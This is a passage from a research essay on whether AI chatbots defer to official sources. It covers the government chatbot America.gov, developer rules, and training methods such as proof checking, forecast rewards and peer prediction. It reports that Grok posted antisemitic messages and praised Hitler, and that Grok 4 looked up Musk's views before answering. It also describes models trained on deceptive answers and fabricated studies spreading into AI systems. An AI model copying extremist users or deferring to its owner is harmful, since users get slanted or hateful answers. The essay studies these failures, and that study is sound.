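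America.gov, Donald Trump's new AI chatbot, contradicted him within hours. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, compared its answers with Trump's recent statements. Trump had said that grocery prices had come way down since Joe Biden left office, and the chatbot cited official price data showing they had not. He had said that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden, and it gave a figure of 139 farm bankruptcies for 2023. He had also said that the United States required 72 "jabs" for children, and it replied that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that its answers also contradicted him on climate change.

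The chatbot was still relying on an official source when it followed the written record over another official source, the head of the government. On prices and bankruptcies, the record was also more accurate, because agencies had compiled it by counting. Following the record protected users as long as nobody with power over the agencies rewrote it.

Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. She reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) that it got some right and some wrong, and that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs. On the day of the launch, Kennedy had told an audience that AI could give patients "a second opinion" better informed than any doctor's. An opinion assembled from his department's pages is not independent of the department,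 so on Goldman's test its agreement with the department adds no evidence.

Such a chatbot can give a wrong answer either by faithfully repeating a false page or by misreporting a true one. A tester can tell which happened by comparing each wrong answer with the page it cites. The overall score is less informative, because a journalist naturally picks subjects on which the government is likely to be wrong. The score is also subject to chance. If a chatbot answered 30 of 37 questions correctly, its long-run accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from about 66% to 91%.

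"Official government sources" disagree with one another. When the CDC changed its page, it kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" under an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, but added an asterisk. CBS News found that other health agencies' pages on vaccines and autism had not changed by the following afternoon. Four days after the change, Larson (2025), a toxicologist, formally asked the department to withdraw the page, and that request is now also on a government website. A search program that treated every federal website as reliable could therefore retrieve the new claim, the old heading or Larson's request.

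### Answers that came and went

America.gov's answers changed over time. Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026) noticed in *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements* that it began refusing questions about the 2020 election while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Legum found that it would not discuss grocery prices that afternoon but did so again by the evening. The next morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020, and the chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary". A colleague in Arkansas asked the same question and was told that Biden had won. By the time Lotz's article appeared, Lotz was getting that answer too.

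The headline of Weissert's article attributes the refusals to the White House. The other reports are more careful. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) says it is unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings, and notes that the chatbot still corrected Trump's claims about inflation on the day it declined to discuss the election. Lotz's experts offered several explanations. The operators may have changed the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. Or the question may be so close to the line between facts and politics that the chatbot answers or declines at random.

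Lotz also learned that the site may store answers and reuse them for up to two hours. A tester who asked the same question twenty times in an hour might get the same stored answer each time, and the calculation for repeated answers would then greatly overstate the evidence. Repeated questions need to be asked hours apart and from different places.

None of these explanations requires a change in what the underlying models had learned about the election. A refusal shows what the operators or safeguards allow the chatbot to discuss, but very little about what truthfulness training taught the model.

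### Separating the model from the page

A test of deference should separate what a chatbot learned in training from what it finds through web search, because the two may give different answers. A model whose training text ends before 19 November 2025 cannot have learned of the CDC's change, so without search it will probably give the older answer, whether or not it tends to defer to agencies. With search, it may read the new page, and models in experiments tended to favour government sources when documents conflicted.

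Researchers can measure the influence of the page by switching search off and putting the text in the prompt themselves. A simple measure is

page effect = P("no link" | old CDC page) − P("no link" | new CDC page)

A model that answered "no link" 98% of the time with the old page and 90% with the new one would have a page effect of 8 percentage points. That figure combines the influence of the CDC's name and the page's arguments. To separate them, researchers could use the method of the source-cue experiments and attribute the same new text to a private campaign group in half of the prompts.

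A model that ignored the CDC's name might still be following majority opinion. Paediatricians, autism researchers and charities all rejected the new page, as did former CDC officials and most press coverage. To separate the effect of majority opinion from that of the evidence, researchers could describe an invented vaccine, tell the model that most specialists see no link with some disorder, and vary only the data. In one version, a large study gives a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02, like the Danish one. In the other, a small study gives 0.60 to 1.60, which is compatible with a 60% rise in risk. A model that weighs evidence should be much less sure in the second version that there is no link, whereas one that counts experts would be equally sure in both.

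The evidence can also be fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and posted fabricated studies about it online. The papers named a university that does not exist, and one line stated that the whole paper was made up. Despite these clues, the falsehood spread into AI systems.

### The rules that developers write

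Developers also publish rules on how their models should handle such disputes. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the most direct. Anthropic wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. It also says that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts. On clear empirical questions, it wants Claude to state the answer plainly even if some people will not welcome it.

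OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour, puts more weight on sources. By default, a model should focus on factual accuracy and reliability. Where there are several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those supported by reliable evidence. In the CDC case, this favours the researchers, whose studies are better. But a model might also mention the agency's position as a significant view, and readers might mistake this for a sign of real scientific doubt. The rule's success depends on how well the model judges which evidence is reliable.

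Both companies' stated goals are weak evidence of what their models have learned. Anthropic may train Claude to value independence from official bodies and still teach it deference by using labels copied from those bodies. ChatGPT's answers on measles fit OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's equally well.

xAI took a more suspicious line with Grok. In instructions it published in May 2025, the company told the version of Grok that replies to posts on X to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In early July 2025 it added that Grok should assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and deleted posts.

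The record does not establish that the instruction to distrust the media was to blame. xAI said that a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had brought back older instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. On this account, Grok was copying extremist users. That is also a failure of independence, since a model told to doubt established sources still has to get its claims from somewhere.

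Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, showed this in a milder form. Users found that it sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when someone asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it should look up what the company or Musk had said. The company then instructed it to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Distrusting one authority had left the model open to deferring to another who was less qualified on most of the questions.

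### The federal standard for truth-seeking models

The US government also has a written standard for the language models that federal agencies buy. Trump set it in July 2025 by signing an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

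The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to obtain documents from the sellers, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies on these requirements rather than a list of approved answers. This is a real safeguard against the capture that Evans and colleagues worried about, though an agency still has to decide whether a disputed answer was truthful.

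Set side by side, the four standards lead to different treatment of the CDC's page:

| Rule | What it treats as the standard | What it implies about vaccines and autism |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Evidence and sound reasoning, even against official bodies | No link, stated as firmly as the studies allow |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Accuracy and reliable evidence | No link, possibly with the CDC's view mentioned |
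| xAI's instructions of July 2025 | Substantiated claims, with media opinion presumed biased | Depends on which sources Grok finds and believes |
| Executive order of July 2025 | Scientific inquiry and objectivity, with uncertainty acknowledged | Disputed, because each side can cite the text |

Researchers could cite the order's reference to scientific inquiry to support a plain "no". The health department could cite the order's clause on incomplete information to support "not ruled out", which is almost the wording it used to defend the CDC page. The researchers have the better reading, since the clause concerns gaps in reliable information and every scientific claim would be uncertain if remote possibilities counted. But the agencies that judge compliance belong to the same administration that changed the page. If the government ends a contract over a breach, the order also lets it charge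 the seller for the cost of removing the model. A company that cannot predict how officials will read the clause therefore has a financial reason to prefer a model that declines to answer.

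## Training signals that do not come from authorities

Developers can train a model to be truthful using rewards that no agency, encyclopedia or rater sets. A computer program can check a mathematical proof, and developers can compare a forecast with what eventually happens. Researchers can also score an answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers, without knowing which answer is right. People still choose the questions and sometimes the judges, so expert or official opinion can continue to shape what the model learns.

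### Proofs that a program can check

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, describe a form of reinforcement learning that has made models better at mathematics and programming. The model earns a reward for passing an objective test, such as running its code successfully or matching an exact numerical solution. A numerical solution is still a label, because somebody wrote the answer key. A proof checker needs no key. Lean, a widely used one, reads a theorem and a proof written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. A developer could use the reward

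R = 1 if the checker accepts the proof, 0 if it does not

and nothing in it depends on what mathematicians expect to be true.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's models produced two results that went against such expectations. One concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables and is met if at least one of them has the required value. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a note from two years earlier in which he called the hypothesis "widely believed". One reason he gave was that many people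 had looked for a fast method and failed, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence.

Lance Fortnow, who writes the same blog, explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows roughly as

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can hold. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With C set to 1 and logarithms in base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Decades of running programs on real problems could not have shown anyone that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and two researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

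The other result concerns matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers expected 2 to be the true value. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) had attributed such opinions to "a sense of how the world should be". In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. By then, several mathematicians had re-proved part of this result, that 9/4 is achievable, and Shpilka (2026) had written out the method in full in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

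A checker does not favour contrarian answers either. Gasarch lists four unproven assumptions he had liked. The 2026 results refuted three of them, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and proved the fourth, the unique games conjecture. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for both that refutation and the proof of the conjecture. (One success in four is no measure of how often experts are right, since Gasarch was writing because so many of his favourites had just fallen.)

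A model wrote these proofs, and Lean then accepted them. The results therefore show what a checker-based reward would favour, but not how training on it affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

### What a checker leaves to people

People choose the statements that a model is asked to prove. If a developer had asked only for a proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no answer could have earned the reward, because no such proof exists. To avoid building the expected answer into the task, the developer has to reward a proof of either the statement or its negation. People also decide which problems are worth attempting. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts from OpenAI that resolved 372 "major" open problems, and mathematicians judge which problems count as major. The model solved under 10% of the problems it received, so even in mathematics most questions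 produced no answer.

The formal statement may also differ from the claim people care about. For the 9/4 result, OpenAI used a tool called Comparator, which checks that a proof establishes exactly a given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A reader can then skip the long proof and just compare the short statement with the intended claim. Maier did this and found a small gap, which is that the written theorem allows algorithms to divide and the formal version does not. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields such as the ordinary numbers, but it took someone who knew the subject to recognize this.

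Mistakes are more likely in proofs that no proof checker has verified. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error, and none had a formal proof.

### From theorems to disputed facts

It would be natural to hope that a model trained this way becomes independent-minded in general. There are several reasons to doubt it.

A proof checker such as Lean tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but disputes over empirical claims are usually about whether the premises are true. With suitable definitions, Lean would accept the argument that the COVID-19 virus travels only in droplets, droplets fall to the ground within two metres, and so nobody catches the virus from someone ten metres away. The first premise is false, and in April 2020 a model would most likely have taken it from the WHO.

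Mathematicians had also presented the two expectations only as a hypothesis and a conjecture, and they gave them up quickly. Fortnow wrote within days that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was "toast", although he had not verified the proof himself. A model that refutes a conjecture contradicts something its holders already called a guess. It needs a different kind of independence to doubt an agency that states its view as fact.

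Finally, a model that follows evidence everywhere and one that follows proofs in mathematics but institutions on everything else would both earn full reward on theorems. Researchers could tell them apart by running the source-cue experiments on a model before and after training on proofs, to see whether a false note from a "verified source" overturns fewer of its answers about history or medicine after the training.

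### Forecasts that events settle

Most disputed claims are about the world, and the world sometimes supplies the answer. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet money on future events. For each question they chose a date before the deadline, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was

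R = −(p − y)²

where p is the model's probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score with a minus sign. If the true chance of the event is q, the average reward works out as

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The model has no control over the second term, so it does best by reporting q.

Suppose an agency announces that it is 95% sure an outbreak will end by June, and announcements like this come true 70% of the time. A model that repeats the agency's 95% scores −0.2725 on average, and one that answers 70% scores −0.21. Repeating the agency's figure lowers the model's score because the agency, though usually right, is right less often than it claims. In this respect, outcome training favours trusting a source according to its record.

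However, a single outcome can reward the worse forecast. In the example, the outbreak ends on time in 70% of cases, and in each of those the model that copied the agency scores better. The honest forecast's advantage appears only over many questions. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, it scores better about 98% of the time. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding one realised outcome can also encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it.

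Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,265 later questions. Their best version had also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. In the table, calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
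|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before outcome training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Best version after outcome training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Beating o1 was a notable result for a small model in 2025, though o1 is now several generations old. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

The reward alone does not guarantee honest probabilities, because the training method can distort it. In GRPO, a common method, a model gives several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards within the group, which makes rare, large mistakes count for less. Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the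 division. The model trained with the division gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved that this division can shift the probabilities a model learns to report. They also let the model search for its own evidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events, asking for forecasts on several dates before each event was settled. All of the events were settled after the model's release, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. On 230 new events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of events on which its favoured outcome came true rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. (These questions often have more than two possible outcomes and use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures are not comparable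 with those in the table.)

Ye and colleagues tested whether training had made the model better at handling evidence or only at sounding suitably unsure. They collected the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models that could not search. All of these models forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. The trained model also did better than the untrained one, by about 0.06 when both read the same articles and by 0.035 when neither had any. So more than half of that 0.06 may come from better default probabilities, and the rest from better use of the articles. Outcome training can also teach a style of answering, although stating realistic probabilities is a much more useful habit than debunking.

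### Whether forecasting models copy the crowd

A model could also earn a good reward by finding the current betting odds and repeating them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that this makes comparing models with human forecasters circular. There is a real incentive to copy the odds, since *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found the market price to be the most powerful single input on questions that have one.

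The model that Turtel and colleagues trained did more than copy market prices. Its prompt contained headlines instead of prices, and a perfect copy of the market would have scored 0.151, much better than the model's 0.190. The researchers also simulated a one-share bet against the market price on every test question, adding a cent to each for costs. The model's bets made $52, compared with $39 for o1's. A model that copied the market price would have had no basis for choosing a side and, if the prices were fair, would have lost about $13 in costs. If the bets were independent, chance would typically move the total by about $14, so the profit suggests the model had some information that the market price lacked. Many of the questions probably concerned related events, which weakens this evidence.

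Ye and colleagues measured how far the model's forecasts were from the market's by comparing the probability each gave to the actual outcome. Before training, the model gave that outcome about 48% as much probability as the market did, on a geometric average. It would have done equally well by spreading its probability evenly over the options. Training raised the figure to about 67%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same search tools, reached about 69%. None of these models did as well as the market, so none can have been reproducing its odds faithfully.

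*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes scoring a model by its edge over the crowd. If m is the market's probability, one such score would be

(m − y)² − (p − y)²

which is zero for a pure copier and positive for a forecaster that adds something. This makes copying visible in a test. As a training reward it would change little, because the model cannot affect the first term and its best answer is still its honest probability. For a model with no information of its own, that means staying close to the market.

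### Which claims outcomes can settle

Forecast questions need a deadline and an agreed way to decide what happened. Few scientific disputes come in this form. "Do vaccines cause autism?", for example, has no resolution date. A developer could instead ask whether a registered study of half a million children will report a higher rate of autism among those who received a certain vaccine. The answer would then depend on a measurement, but also on the people who made and reported it.

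Many outcomes that a model could be trained to predict are official statements. The question "Will the CDC revise its page on vaccines by December?" has a clear answer, but learning to get it right means learning to predict the CDC. A training set full of such questions would reward a model equally for tracking institutions and for tracking reality. Questions about hospital admissions or rainfall avoid this problem as long as the responsible agency reports the figures honestly.

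The source of the questions matters for the same reason. Polymarket's questions reflect what interests bettors, including how far an American football player would run with the ball in the Super Bowl. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, along with 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus. If news articles supply both the questions and the answers, a model trained on them will learn any error that the press as a whole makes about what happened.

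*FutureWorld* (2026) goes further by training on questions that are still open when the model answers and rewarding it after the event, so the answers cannot leak beforehand. For questions about slow-moving science, though, the reward might arrive years after anyone needed the model.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction tries to do without both outcomes and labels. Economists developed it to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

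1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate scoring model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after reading a second model's answer.
3. The second model earns a reward if its answer made the first one easier to predict.

If A is the answer to be predicted and B is the answer that earns the reward, the reward is

log P(A given B) − log P(A)

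Suppose the scoring model gives A a probability of 20% before reading B. If B raises this to 50%, B scores log 2.5, or about 0.92. If B misleads the model and the probability falls to 10%, B scores about −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of answers and adds up the scores.

The idea is that knowledge helps people predict others' answers, including their mistakes. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often predict the wrong answers others will give, but someone who was fooled by it cannot predict the right one. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models share background expectations, answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying when the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives them higher rewards. This still holds approximately when their expectations differ, provided the group is large and varied enough.

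In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used peer prediction scores to pick better and worse answers, and trained the model on 120,000 such pairs with DPO. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Asking a judge model to rate the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

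A model that could not have answered many of the questions still provided a useful reward. But the same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive. The training seems to have restored answers the deceptive model already had, without adding new ones.

The theorem also concerns honesty rather than truth, and several models can honestly believe the same falsehood. If most participants have absorbed the view that a disease is not airborne, an answer repeating that view might raise the scoring model's probability for another such answer from 90% to 95%, which earns a small reward. A dissenting answer might lower it to 80%, which brings a penalty more than twice as large. A dissenter could avoid the penalty by adding that most agencies disagree, since this would help predict the other answers, but it would then be rewarded for describing the consensus.

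Limits of this kind appeared in the experiments. When one of four participants was deceptive, honest answers scored higher. When two or three were, a scoring model with 7 billion parameters gave deceptive answers higher scores. A much smaller scoring model still favored honest answers with two deceivers, but its results were mixed with three. The scores also tracked accuracy better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with more errors. Qiu and colleagues suspect that expectations differ less in scientific and technical subjects. Questions about popular beliefs and official advice look much more like general knowledge than like mathematics.

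### Polling several models

A simpler way to use agreement is to ask several models and take the most common answer. According to the jury theorem, this works well if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on much of the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that polling different models, or one model repeatedly, usually did not make answers more truthful across several sets of questions and forecasts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify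 which one.

Taking a majority vote among models can also slightly increase how often a popular falsehood is chosen. On selected questions from TruthfulQA, *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that majority voting produced a plausible false answer 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best single model. A system that learned how to combine the models' answers lowered the rate to 26.1%.

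*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among different models becomes more accurate as their errors become less correlated. But some shared errors remain whichever models are chosen, and an institutional error found throughout their training text would be one of them.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from a medical question-answering system built on Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed at once on 746 questions, and on 100 of these (13.4%) they were all wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement among eight samples from one model is unlikely to be strong evidence that an answer is correct, and a system that uses agreement to measure confidence will not flag any of these errors.

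Wang and colleagues then had the system search for evidence against its own unanimous answer and answer again. Across tests, it abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. At the midpoint of each range, it would abandon about 20 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA and about 28 of the 646 right ones. An abandoned answer would then have about a 42% chance of being wrong, up from 13.4% before the search. That is a good reason to consult a doctor, but not to adopt the opposite answer. The system kept most of its wrong answers, either because the search found no good enough evidence against them or because the model repeated its mistake despite the evidence.

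Wang and colleagues combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. When the system answered only the 55% of unanimous questions that looked safest, its error rate on those questions fell to 9.0%. But the researchers needed questions with known answers to choose the cut-off, and they took those answers from the exam's answer key. If the key contained a mistake, the procedure would count a model that repeated it as safe to trust.
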